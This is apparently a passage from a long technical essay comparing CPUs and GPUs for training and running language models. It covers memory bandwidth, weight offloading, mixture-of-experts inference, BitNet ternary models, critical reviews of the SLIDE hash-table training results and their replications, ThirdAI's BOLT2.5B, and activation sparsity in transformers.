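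The gaming card again comes out far ahead per dollar. Its memory is slower than an H100's HBM, but its arithmetic is slower by a larger factor, so it needs less data reuse than an H100. But its memory is small. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and just storing them in 8 bits each would take at least 21 of these cards, three B300s, or one server with a terabyte of ordinary memory.

That terabyte is also cheap. Wang, Hou and colleagues give rough prices of $3 per gigabyte for DDR5 and $30 for HBM, though such figures date quickly because of the memory chip shortage. At those prices, enough memory to hold the DeepSeek weights would cost about $2,000 in DDR5 or $20,000 in HBM. But nobody can buy HBM separately and plug it in, so the real alternative to DDR5 is three B300s, which cost about $165,000.

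### Offloading

Training takes much more memory than storing the weights alone. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for the optimiser state, made up of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that determine the size of each update. At that rate, a 13-billion-parameter model like Fugaku-LLM needs 208 GB, which is too much for one H100 but fits easily in a server's CPU memory. Someone with too few GPUs can therefore offload part of this data to CPU memory, and either send it to the GPU when needed or process it on the CPU.

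The optimiser state is well suited to CPU memory because each training step reads and writes it only once. For the 13-billion-parameter model on one H100, with a batch of a million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 200 seconds at 40% of peak. The GPU then sends 26 GB of gradients to the CPU, which updates the weights and sends 26 GB back. The two transfers take 0.8 seconds at 64 GB/s, the nominal speed of a current slot connection (PCI Express 5.0), and the Xeon needs another 0.6 seconds to read and write the optimiser state. The slowdown is under 1%. Real software will be slower, and smaller batches make the overhead proportionally larger, but in principle a CPU's memory can hold most of what the GPU would otherwise have to store, with little slowdown.

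Offloading the weights themselves is harder because the GPU uses them throughout the step. It is worthwhile only if the GPU uses each weight for many tokens before discarding it. Wang, Hou and colleagues measured this on a machine with two AMD server CPUs, 1.15 TB of memory and RTX 5090 cards, running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. While the model reads a long prompt, their software streams the weights from CPU memory to the card layer by layer and discards them after use. One card processed up to 1,200 tokens per second. At 37 billion active parameters and 2 FLOP per parameter, that is 89 teraFLOP/s, about a fifth of the card's 8-bit peak. If the card would otherwise have averaged 40% of that peak, offloading roughly halved its speed.

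The roofline model predicts the prompt length at which the slowdown should disappear. The card has a peak of 419 teraFLOP/s in 8 bits and receives weights at 64 GB/s, so to reach its peak it must do about 6,500 FLOP for each byte that arrives, which means using each weight for about 3,300 tokens. Each token uses only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the prompt has to be 32 times longer, or about 105,000 tokens, to reach peak speed, and half that to reach half of peak. Wang, Hou and colleagues give 50,000 tokens as an example of a prompt length at which computation becomes the bottleneck. A training batch of a million tokens is also well past that point. They mention ES-MoE, a training system from 2024 that offloads experts and processes them one after another to make room for larger batches.

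### Generating text with mixture-of-experts models

When the batch is small, it is better to leave the weights in the CPU's memory and let the CPU do the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 20 billion expert parameters per token, or 20 GB at 8 bits each. Sending them to the GPU over the 32 GB/s connection in Chen and colleagues' machine would take more than 0.6 seconds per token, while the machine's two Intel CPUs can read them from their own memory in less than 0.05 seconds. Chen and colleagues' software, KTransformers, therefore puts the attention layers and the experts that every token uses on one GPU and leaves the other experts to the CPUs. According to LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025), this division lets a single machine with limited GPU memory run trillion-parameter models.

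Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has about 37 billion active parameters per token, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits each. A server with 460 GB/s of bandwidth can read 18.5 GB about 25 times a second, so one user gets at most about 25 tokens per second, however many cores the server has. Two B300s have enough memory to hold the whole model at 4 bits and could in principle reach 865 tokens per second.

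Measured speeds are in the expected range. Wang, Hou and colleagues generated 28 tokens per second with 4-bit weights and 21.5 with the original 8-bit weights on their own machine, which has 1,228 GB/s of CPU memory bandwidth. KTransformers reached about 22 on the same machine with 4-bit weights. The CPUs account for about 60% of the time per token, which implies that they read the experts at around 730 GB/s in the 8-bit test, or 60% of the theoretical bandwidth. People read at 5 to 7 tokens per second, so all these speeds are comfortable for chatting, but they are slow for an AI agent that must write thousands of tokens before it acts.

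The older software that Chen and colleagues started from generated only 4.7 tokens per second with 16-bit weights on two CPUs and an A100, partly because the CPUs and the GPU mostly took turns. KTransformers can delay the results of some experts by one layer, so that the GPU can start its next task while the CPUs finish. This changes the model's calculations slightly. Delaying six of the eight chosen experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, by 0.5%, whereas leaving out the same six lowered it by 13.3%. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes a newer system, Apex, that either computes an expert on the CPU or sends it to the GPU, depending on how many tokens need it at that moment.

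### One user and a thousand users

All of this works for one person, or a few. A company serving the public puts many users' tokens into one batch and reads each weight once for all of them, which raises the arithmetic intensity. Small batches help mixture-of-experts models little, because different users' tokens need different experts. If six tokens each pick 8 of 256 experts at random, they need about 44 experts in total, so the CPUs read 5.5 times as much expert data for six times as many tokens. Wang, Hou and colleagues found that six simultaneous users raised total output by a factor of only 1.61, so each user got about 6 tokens per second instead of 21.5.

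Suppose a provider wants to give every user 20 tokens per second, which Wang, Hou and colleagues take as the baseline for cloud services. Each step can then take at most 50 milliseconds. A Xeon 6980P can read 31 GB in that time, enough to serve two users of DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. Two B300s can read the entire model in 21 milliseconds, and at 40% of peak they can do enough arithmetic for about 1,200 users. The true number is lower, because every user's conversation also takes up memory. But even if it is 300, the B300s serve 150 times as many people as the Xeon for nine times the price, which makes CPUs badly uneconomic for commercial chat services.

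The cost gap shrinks again if users accept slower output. The Xeon takes about 0.55 seconds to read the whole model. With around 775 texts in progress at once, its speed would be limited by arithmetic rather than memory, and at 40% of peak it could produce 1,400 tokens per second in total, or 1.8 for each text. The two B300s would produce 17 times as much, making the CPU about twice as expensive per token, the same as in training, where arithmetic is also the limit.

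### Models with ternary weights

Another way around the bandwidth limit is to store each weight in fewer bits. In BitNet b1.58, a design from Microsoft Research, almost every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Each of these weights carries log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, about a tenth as much as a 16-bit number. The arithmetic is also simpler, because multiplying a number by −1, 0 or +1 only requires subtracting, skipping or adding it.

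*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its weights take up 0.4 GB, excluding the vocabulary tables, compared with 1.4 to 4.8 GB for five ordinary models of similar size. On a laptop CPU it took 29 milliseconds per token, and the others took 41 to 124. It averaged 54.2 over the benchmarks, just behind the best of the five, Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 55.2. The BitNet model was better than Qwen2.5 at school mathematics and worse at general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming.

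The speed comparison somewhat overstates BitNet's advantage, because the other models ran at full precision, which few people would choose on a laptop. Compressing Qwen2.5 to 4 bits after training shrinks it to 0.7 GB. Ma and colleagues found that this lowers its average score by about four points, to a little below BitNet's. Ternary training therefore gives a better trade-off between size and quality, but the fair comparison is 0.4 GB with 0.7 GB, a much smaller gap than at full precision.

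The CPU software for these models, bitnet.cpp, includes a method that replaces multiplication with table lookups. Three ternary weights have 27 possible combinations, and all except (0, 0, 0) form pairs that differ only in sign, such as (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). Four bits can identify the pair and a fifth the sign, for an average of 1.67 bits per weight. For each group of three inputs, the program calculates the possible sums once, then looks up the right one for every row of the matrix. In *1-bit AI Infra*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured speeds 2.4 to 6.2 times those of ordinary 16-bit software on an Intel laptop chip, with energy savings of 72% to 82%.

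The best-known claim about bitnet.cpp is that it can run a 100-billion-parameter model on a single CPU at human reading speed. In the 2024 tests it generated 6.6 tokens per second on an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip with unusually fast memory, and 1.7 on the Intel laptop. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bitnet.cpp*, later got 7.45 on the Apple chip and 1.69 on the laptop. More seriously, no trained ternary model with 100 billion parameters exists. The appendix to the 2024 paper describes the tested models as "dummy setups", networks of the right shape that are useful only for measuring speed. Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T* page advertises a "100B-parameter variant" without mentioning this. In 2026, *Litespark Inference For CPUs* still described the 2-billion-parameter model as the only public ternary model of significant scale at the time of its research. Whether ternary weights work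 as well at 100 billion parameters is an open question, and Ma and colleagues list larger models as future work.

### What hardware trained these models

Running a model on a CPU doesn't show that it could be trained on one. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, data-centre GPUs made for the Chinese market, according to its technical report. Ma and colleagues don't say what hardware they used to train BitNet. Vaidhya, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models* that they trained TriTera, another ternary family with up to 3.6 billion parameters, on the AMD data-centre accelerators of the American supercomputer Frontier.

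Ternary weights also save little memory during training. Each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, which a weight limited to −1, 0 or +1 cannot record. Both teams therefore kept floating-point weights throughout training and rounded them to these three values in each forward pass. By the usual rule, the BitNet model took about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP to train, more than Fugaku-LLM, although the trained model can run on a laptop.

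### Generation inside training

Training now involves more generation than it used to, because reinforcement learning requires a lot of it. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3 this way. The update is ordinary training with large batches, but the model first has to write the attempts one token at a time, which depends on memory bandwidth.

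Nobody is waiting to read the attempts, so a CPU could work on hundreds of them at once and keep its arithmetic units busy, but each one would take a long time. At 1.8 tokens per second, a 30,000-token attempt takes four and a half hours, compared with 25 minutes at 20 tokens per second. If each update has to wait for the attempts before it, a thousand updates take about 190 days instead of 17. Developers can reduce the delay by letting generation run ahead of the updates, but the model then learns from slightly outdated attempts. They can also spread the weights over a dozen servers so that each reads less per token, but the servers then have to exchange results at every layer for every token.

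## Training on CPUs with hash tables: the SLIDE results

The estimates so far assume that a CPU does all the arithmetic a GPU would do. SLIDE, the method that beat a data-centre GPU in 2019, skips most of it. Only a small part of a very wide layer matters for any one training example, and a CPU can find roughly that part with hash tables. SLIDE was faster on the tasks its developers chose, but partly because the GPU in the comparison ran far more slowly than it could have. Another group later got the same method to run much faster on a gaming GPU. Outside groups have also had trouble getting SLIDE to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

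### How SLIDE picks out a few units

Each unit in a layer has its own list of weights (a column of the weight matrix W). The program computes a unit's output, or activation, by multiplying each weight by the matching input and adding up the results. This sum, called the inner product, tends to be large when the weights and the input point in similar directions. If only a few thousand of a layer's hundreds of thousands of units will have a sizeable inner product with a given input, computing the others is mostly wasted effort, but it is difficult to know which ones to skip without computing them all first.

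Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) is a shortcut for finding similar vectors (lists of numbers). A hash function turns a vector into a short code, and a hash table has a bucket for each code. LSH tends to give similar vectors the same code, which puts them in the same bucket. SimHash, one of the versions of LSH in SLIDE, draws a random plane through the origin and records which side of it a vector is on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees are on the same side with probability p = 1 − θ/180. This probability is 0.8 for vectors 36 degrees apart and 0.5 for perpendicular vectors.

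One such bit is too little to go on, so SLIDE joins K of them into a code and repeats the process for L separate tables. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019), in *SLIDE*, train a network as follows:

1. The program gives all weights random starting values, hashes each unit's weight vector L times, and puts the unit's number into the matching bucket of each table.
2. For each training example, it hashes the layer's input with the same functions and collects the units it finds in the matching buckets. These are the active units.
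3. It computes the activations of the active units and treats all the others as zero. In the output layer, the predicted probabilities add up to 1 over the active units alone.
4. The backward pass goes only through active units and changes only the weights between them.
5. As the weights change, some units no longer belong in their old buckets, so the program rehashes them from time to time.

Rehashing a layer of 205,443 units took 18 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the hash codes. To limit this time, Chen and colleagues first rehashed after 50 batches and then at exponentially growing intervals, since weights change most at the start of training.

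SLIDE also makes good use of a CPU's many cores. Each example in a batch has its own thread, and the threads write their updates straight into the shared weights without locking them. Two threads can overwrite each other's updates, but this does little harm if it is rare. In the larger of the two tests, each example activated about 3,000 of 670,091 units. If the units activated by two examples were independent, the examples would share only about 13.

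### The chance of finding a unit

A unit's code matches the input's code in one table only if all K bits agree, which has probability p^K. The unit fails to match in all L tables with probability (1 − p^K)^L. The chance that at least one table returns it is therefore

1 − (1 − p^K)^L

Chen and colleagues used K = 9 hash functions per table and L = 50 tables for Delicious-200K, the smaller dataset. If p is the chance that one hash function gives the input and a unit the same value, a single table returns the unit 0.2% of the time at p = 0.5 and 13% of the time at p = 0.8. The chance that at least one of the 50 tables returns it is about 9% at p = 0.5, 40% at p = 0.6, 87% at p = 0.7 and 99.9% at p = 0.8. A larger K lowers these probabilities, and a larger L raises the chance that at least one table returns the unit.

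But 9% of 205,443 units is about 19,000, far more than SLIDE is meant to compute. SLIDE therefore opens the tables in random order and stops when it has enough units, about 1,000 in this test. Nine bits give 512 buckets per table, so if the units were evenly spread, each bucket would hold about 400 and SLIDE would stop after three tables. It may open more because it limits the size of its buckets. With three tables, the chance of finding a unit is 35% at p = 0.8 and 0.6% at p = 0.5.

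SLIDE thus misses many of the best units, but its random sample strongly favours them, and this seems to be enough. Chen and colleagues also tried selecting the units that appeared in the most hash tables. This selection took far longer, and the network learned hardly any faster per batch.

### How much work it saves

A weight connects a unit in one layer to a unit in the next, and SLIDE uses the weight only if both units are active. If a fraction s of the units in each layer is active, SLIDE uses a fraction s² of the weights. With 0.5% of units active, that is one weight in 40,000.

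The tests didn't achieve a saving of this size, because only the output layer had hash tables. The network for Amazon-670K, the larger dataset, has a single hidden layer of 128 units, all of which are active for every example. SLIDE therefore used a fraction s of the output weights rather than s².

Each example in Amazon-670K is a product described by about 75 of 135,909 possible features. The network predicts which of 670,091 other products a buyer might also want. The table shows where the network's weights are and how many multiply-adds they require in a forward pass, excluding hashing.

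| Part of the network | Weights | Multiply-adds per example, all units | Multiply-adds per example, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden layer | 17.4 million | about 9,600 | about 9,600 |
| Hidden layer to output | 85.8 million | 85.8 million | about 384,000 |

The output layer holds 83% of the weights and accounts for almost all the arithmetic. SLIDE cuts that arithmetic by a factor of about 220, so this network is close to ideal for the method.

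### The 2019 tests

Chen and colleagues ran SLIDE on two 22-core Intel Xeon processors. For comparison, they trained the same network with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, on the same CPUs and on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Three of the six authors worked at Intel, which had an interest in the result, but the team published its code.

On Amazon-670K, SLIDE took 2 hours and the V100 took 5.5, so SLIDE was 2.7 times as fast. Larger memory pages and vector instructions then made SLIDE about 1.3 times faster, raising the ratio to 3.5. The paper's abstract reports this result as 1 hour for SLIDE and 3.5 hours for the GPU. These times aren't quite consistent with the earlier ones, since a change to SLIDE can't have sped up the GPU, but the ratios agree. On Delicious-200K, where the task is to tag web bookmarks, SLIDE was only 1.8 times as fast as the GPU before these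 optimisations.

SLIDE learned as much per batch as TensorFlow in these tests. Its hash tables were finding useful output units, since choosing units at random worked much worse. Sampled softmax, TensorFlow's standard method for random selection, needed 20% of the units to get decent accuracy and still levelled off below SLIDE, which used less than 0.5%.

SLIDE's speed gain was much smaller than its saving in arithmetic. On Amazon-670K, it was 8 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, or 10 times after the memory optimisations, although it did about 220 times less arithmetic in the output layer. The time spent on hashing explains some of the difference, but scattered memory lookups explain more. Chen and colleagues found that waiting for memory was the biggest source of lost time.

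### A faster version for newer CPUs

The next improvement also came from memory use. In *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021) noticed that the original program scattered its examples and weights across memory. They stored both in long continuous blocks, so data fetched for one thread was often useful to another. They also used wider vector instructions and the 16-bit format bfloat16.

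The new version was 2 to 7 times as fast as the original on the same CPUs. Daghaghi and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.7 to vector instructions and bfloat16 together, which leaves a factor of about four for the memory changes in the best case. But on one of the three datasets, using bfloat16 for the weights as well as the activations made training 2.8 times slower.

The factor of 2 to 7 compares two versions of SLIDE, not SLIDE with a GPU. The next table gives the GPU comparison, showing speeds per pass through the training data with TensorFlow on one V100 GPU set to 1. The 48-core machine has two processors and the 112-core machine has four.

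| Software and machine | Amazon-670K | WikiLSHTC-325K | Text8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, 48 cores | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| TensorFlow, 112 cores | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Original SLIDE, 48 cores | 0.79 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| Original SLIDE, 112 cores | 1.1 | 1.44 | 4.7 |
| Improved SLIDE, 48 cores | 3.5 | 2.04 | 9.2 |
| Improved SLIDE, 112 cores | 7.8 | 4.19 | 15.5 |

WikiLSHTC-325K is a dataset for sorting Wikipedia articles into 325,056 categories. Text8 is a body of Wikipedia text on which the network learns to predict a word's neighbours from a vocabulary of about 254,000 words. It does this using word2vec, a 2013 method that produces numerical representations of words, not a model that can write.

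In this comparison, the original SLIDE was slower than the V100 on Amazon-670K with 48 cores, although in 2019 it had been 2.7 times as fast with 44 older cores. Daghaghi and colleagues used 400 hash tables instead of 50, and batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256. They chose the larger batches because even TensorFlow's top prediction was right only about 32% of the time with batches of up to 256, compared with over 35% with batches of 1,024. Large batches also suit GPUs. SLIDE's lead in 2019 therefore came partly from settings that produced a slightly worse model and favoured the CPU.

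In negative sampling, the program always trains the correct labels and compares them with a sample of wrong ones. *A Tale of Two Efficient and Informative Negative Sampling Distributions* (2020), from the same research group, uses LSH tables to choose the wrong labels. On Amazon-670K, its two versions of this method were 10.3 and 11 times as fast per pass as TensorFlow on a GPU, at the same accuracy.

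### Several CPU machines at once

*Distributed SLIDE* (Yan, Medini and colleagues, 2022) splits one network across several machines. Each machine holds some of the units in every layer and keeps its own hash tables for them. The machines exchange activations and gradients only for active units, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. Every machine contributes the same number of active units, so that no machine does most of the work.

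Two machines with 40 CPU cores each, connected by a fast link (100 gigabits per second), matched the speed of an A100 on Amazon-670K and were 4.0 times as fast on Text8. The neural networks again had only one hidden layer.

Yan and colleagues also tested larger networks and batches and measured the time to a target accuracy. The number of GPUs is in brackets.

| Dataset, hidden units and batch size | Target accuracy | Two CPU machines | A100 | V100 |
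|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-670K, 1,024 units, batch 1,024 | 35% | 4,382 s | 3,238 s (1) | 4,278 s (2) |
| Amazon-670K, 1,024 units, batch 2,048 | 35% | 4,275 s | 3,670 s (2) | 5,952 s (5) |
| Text8, 200 units, batch 1,024 | 33% | 6,290 s | 45,182 s (1) | 46,928 s (1) |
| Text8, 200 units, batch 2,048 | 33% | 9,374 s | 110,081 s (1) | 73,290 s (1) |

With the smaller batch on Amazon-670K, the CPU machines took 35% longer overall than a single A100, although Yan and colleagues also report that the machines were 2.1 times as fast per pass through the data. Both figures are comparisons with one A100, which suggests that they come from the same setting. If so, SLIDE needed about 2.8 times as many passes. This casts doubt on other comparisons that count only time per pass, including the table from Daghaghi and colleagues.

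The Text8 results strongly favour CPUs, but something was wrong with the GPU runs. With the larger batch, training took 50% longer on the A100 than on the older V100, although the A100 was about 2.5 times as fast per pass. Yan and colleagues suspect that the A100's automatic use of lower precision slowed learning. Whatever the reason, a better-tuned A100 run would presumably have finished much sooner.

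Their real goal was to use idle cloud machines with few cores and slow links. They tested this at 1 Gbps against Horovod, a standard program for distributed training. On 16-core machines, the times per pass were:

| Machines | Distributed SLIDE | Horovod |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,706 s | 7,388 s |
| 2 | 4,166 s | 275,000 s |
| 4 | 3,260 s | 260,000 s |
| 8 | 3,840 s | 282,000 s |

Yan and colleagues report that their system is 66 to 80 times faster than Horovod on several machines. That is true, but Horovod is so slow over this link that anyone using it would go back to a single machine. Compared with Horovod on one machine, SLIDE on four is 2.3 times as fast, and it gets slower with eight. The first row is more worrying for the method, because the sparse program was only 10% faster than the dense one when each ran on one machine.

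The paper describes this as training an 800-million-parameter model, but the hidden layer had 256 units, which gives only about 206 million weights on Amazon-670K. A network with 1,024 hidden units would have 825 million.

### What the GPU was doing

The V100's time in the 2019 test is suspiciously long. *Implementing SLIDE* (2022), by programmers at the quantitative finance firm G-Research, reports that the original SLIDE code took 0.57 seconds per batch on Amazon-670K with 40 threads. At that speed, SLIDE would process about 12,600 batches in the two hours it took in the 2019 test. Chen and colleagues found that TensorFlow needed the same number of batches to reach the same accuracy, so the V100 would have taken about 1.6 seconds per batch.

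But the matrix products for a batch of 256 examples take only about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A V100, with a 32-bit peak of about 15 teraFLOP/s, could do them in 9 milliseconds. By this estimate, the GPU ran at about half a percent of its peak. The estimate is rough because G-Research used a different CPU, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the GPU would have been idle or waiting most of the time.

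The 2021 results suggest the same thing. On Amazon-670K, TensorFlow ran almost exactly as fast on 112 CPU cores as on the V100, and only 14% faster than on 48 cores. If arithmetic had been the bottleneck, the extra cores should have helped much more. Something in the software, perhaps the way it handled 670,091 labels, seems to have limited its speed on every chip it ran on. Outperforming that software is an achievement, but it does not show that SLIDE on a CPU would be faster than a V100 running better software.

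The GPU's matrix units were hardly used either. On a V100, these units accept only 16-bit inputs, and their peak speed is about eight times the GPU's 32-bit peak. Daghaghi and colleagues tried TensorFlow's automatic conversion to 16 bits, but it converted less than 10% of the operations and slowed training slightly, so they reported the 32-bit results. Their own program used 16-bit numbers on the 112-core machine. They acknowledged the imbalance, saying that they ran the V100 "out-of-box" and didn't look into whether their algorithm could run on a GPU.

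The choice of machines also favoured the CPU. The 2019 test compared a top-of-the-range CPU machine with a mid-range GPU machine, which had one V100 when Nvidia was selling servers with sixteen. Rice University advertised SLIDE as a "cost-saving alternative to GPU" in *Deep learning rethink overcomes major obstacle in AI industry*. But the two Xeons listed at about $5,000 each and a V100 sold for roughly $10,000, so there was little or no saving on the processors. Training 3.5 times faster at equal cost would still be worthwhile, but the GPU in this test was not working properly.

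### The same method on a gaming card

The fairest way to compare the chips is to run the sparse method on both. In *G-SLIDE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues rewrote SLIDE for GPUs and tested it on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card with 11 GB of memory. This took considerable work because there are no ready-made GPU tools for networks in which every example uses different units. In their version, each group of GPU threads handles one example and keeps that example's active units in the small, fast memory on the chip.

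Per pass, the gaming card was 11.9 times as fast on Amazon-670K as the original SLIDE on a 32-core Xeon server, and 20.8 times as fast on WikiLSHTC-325K. Dividing by the speedups that Daghaghi and colleagues measured for the improved CPU version leaves the card about 2 to 3 times as fast on Amazon-670K and 7 to 10 times as fast on WikiLSHTC-325K. This estimate is rough because the CPUs were different.

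In Pan and colleagues' figures, the original SLIDE on the CPU was about twice as fast as TensorFlow on the gaming card on Amazon-670K, but three times slower on WikiLSHTC-325K. An outside group has therefore confirmed that SLIDE on a CPU can be faster than ordinary training on a GPU, but only on one of two datasets and without taking accuracy into account.

They also found that updating the weights can take more time than any other part of a batch, which explains why the savings are smaller than they look. The optimiser, Adam, goes through all the weights after every batch, including those that no example used. Skipping the unused weights would save little, because if 256 examples each activate 3,000 of 670,091 units at random, about two thirds of the units are active for at least one example.

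GPUs may not be the best hardware for this method either. Ko, Rucker and colleagues (2022) compared versions of SLIDE on CPUs, GPUs and reconfigurable dataflow chips, which let a programmer arrange their arithmetic units and connections to suit the task. Their dataflow version was 7.5 times as fast as their GPU version. If sparse training became the standard method, specialised chips might still be the best hardware for it.

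### Whether others get the same accuracy

G-Research rewrote SLIDE in another programming language, Julia, to check its results. With 8 threads, the new program was about as fast per batch as the original, but with 40 threads it was much slower on Amazon-670K. On Delicious-200K, the Julia version learned faster than an ordinary network on a V100 GPU. But that dataset is easier than it seems, because one label appears in almost 40% of the test examples, so a very simple model might also do well.

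On Amazon-670K, where the labels are more evenly spread, G-Research couldn't reproduce the original accuracy. Other hash functions and settings didn't help, and the ordinary network on the GPU learned fastest. Details in the original code also suggested to the programmers that training with hash tables is difficult to get right.

*Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2023) similarly reports that neither SLIDE nor a related method called PGHash could match full training on Amazon-670K or on a Wikipedia dataset with 325,000 labels. With SimHash, both stayed below 30% accuracy on Amazon-670K over the first 5,000 batches. The paper suggests that too few units may be active early in training because the examples in these datasets have few correct labels, about five and three on average, respectively. Pan and colleagues did better but still reached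 only about 90% of TensorFlow's accuracy.

These failures may partly reflect poor tuning. Chen and colleagues, the original team, reached accuracy close to TensorFlow's on Amazon-670K using a hash function other than SimHash. But a training method that works well mainly when its inventors use it is less useful, especially to someone who wants to apply it to a new kind of network.

### ThirdAI and BOLT2.5B

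Anshumali Shrivastava, the Rice professor whose group developed SLIDE, founded ThirdAI in 2021 with his former student Tharun Medini. Three Californian investment firms backed it, according to InnovationMap's *Houston artificial intelligence startup raises $6M in seed funding*. Its main product was BOLT, a proprietary program for training sparse networks on CPUs. *How ThirdAI uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion-Parameter Neural Networks* (Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company spread BOLT over many CPU machines. Shrivastava told TechHQ that "people haven't seen what CPUs can do". ThirdAI's commercial aims were more modest than building frontier models, and it offered in-house chatbots and document search.

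In September 2023, ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, a 2.5-billion-parameter model that it called the first generative language model trained only on CPUs. Training took 20 days on ten Intel server CPUs and used about 40 billion tokens. The company claimed that the model rivalled GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, in its own preliminary tests. GPT-2 XL was a weak comparison by 2023, when GPT-4 was already out.

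It is also unclear how much the sparse method contributed. Training a dense model of this size on 40 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a fiftieth of what Fugaku-LLM took. Doing that on ten CPUs in 20 days requires 35 teraFLOP/s per CPU. The CPUs were Sapphire Rapids, the first generation with AMX matrix units, and a 56-core model running at 2 GHz peaks at about 115 teraFLOP/s. Ordinary dense training at 30% of peak would therefore have taken about as long as the sparse run. That utilisation is plausible, since KTransformers reached 29% on an Intel chip with the same kind of matrix units. A single H100 at 40% of its peak could do the dense run in about 17 days.

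What became of the company after 2023 is uncertain. An unrelated start-up, also called ThirdAI, operates in India and the United States and raised $3 million in February 2026. Entrepreneur India's *Deeptech Startup ThirdAI Bags USD 3 Mn to Expand Operations* (2026) reports that Vivek Vishwakarma and Sainyam Galhotra founded this start-up in 2024, and that it makes software for tracing the causes of faults in factories, including semiconductor plants.

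## Why sparse methods have not replaced dense hardware in large language models

There is no public record of anyone training a leading language model with SLIDE's hash tables, but most leading open models are now sparse. They use mixture of experts, a coarse kind of sparsity in which the chip still multiplies large dense matrices. Language models also have the finer sparsity that SLIDE exploits, sometimes to the same degree, but using it to speed up computation is hard and gets harder as the chip processes more tokens at once.

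### One very wide layer or many narrower ones

SLIDE's largest test network did almost all its arithmetic in a single output layer of 670,091 units, only about five of which were correct answers for any one example. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, does most of its arithmetic in a stack of dozens of blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward layer. Its output layer has one unit per token in the vocabulary, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave this layer out of their model of training because it runs only once per pass, whereas the blocks repeat. In Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, the output layer has 16,384 × 128,256 ≈ 2.1 billion weights, or 0.5% of the total. If hash tables eliminated all of that layer's arithmetic, training would take 0.5% less computation, or about 6.5% less for the 8-billion-parameter version.

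Any large saving has to come from the feed-forward layers, which in larger models account for over two thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic, according to *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026). But each of these layers is fairly narrow. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 of them, each with 14,336 units, and 0.5% of that is about 72 units. With the settings from its 2019 tests, SLIDE would compute 450 hash values to find those 72. Its hash functions take less computation than full inner products, but the search still takes up a much larger share of the work than it does in a layer of 670,091 units.

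### How sparse the activations are

Early language models used a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and over 90% of the activations in their feed-forward layers were zero. Most later models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which turn many values into small numbers instead of exact zeros. Skipping these small numbers changes the model's output slightly, so the useful measure is how many can be skipped without making the output much worse.

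Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept the largest activations, set the rest to zero, and recorded the highest share of zeros at which a model retained 99% of its accuracy. The result depends on which numbers they removed. A modern feed-forward layer has three weight matrices:

y = W₂ (A(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

The matrix W₁ computes a gate for each unit, and A is the activation function. W₃ computes the unit's value, ⊙ multiplies each value by its gate, and W₂ turns the results into the layer's output. The table shows the share of zeros that three of the models tolerated.

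| Model | Gated values | Gates only | Inputs to all three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 66% |

The gated values tolerate the most zeros, but a program has to compute two of the three matrix products to get them, unless it uses a separately trained predictor. Larger models generally tolerate more zeros, and the chat version of Gemma 3 27B tolerated 84%. Even so, Szatkowski and colleagues put the practical speedup from these methods at only 1.3 to 1.5 times.

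Developers can get much higher sparsity by training for it. Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model that uses squared ReLU, has 92.7% zeros according to *BitSparse* (2026). Models that started with SiLU can also be converted. In *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) at Meta replaced SiLU partway through training with a version that outputs zero for negative inputs, and added a penalty on large activations. An 810-million-parameter model reached 89% zeros, and its loss was 0.7% higher than a dense model's after the same amount of training. The same method lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained model from Alibaba, by 1.6 points on a set of benchmarks.

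The program still has to compute every gate to find out which ones are zero. If a fraction s of the units is active, the layer does the work of 1 + 2s matrices instead of 3, so the speedup is 3/(1 + 2s). That gives 2.5 at s = 10% and can never exceed 3. Lomeli and colleagues raised this limit by building the gate matrix from two much smaller ones. On a CPU, a whole model with 5.8 billion parameters ran generation 1.53 times as fast with the ordinary gate and 1.88 times as fast with the smaller one. On a GPU, the speedups were 2.06 and 3.31, but for the feed-forward layers only.

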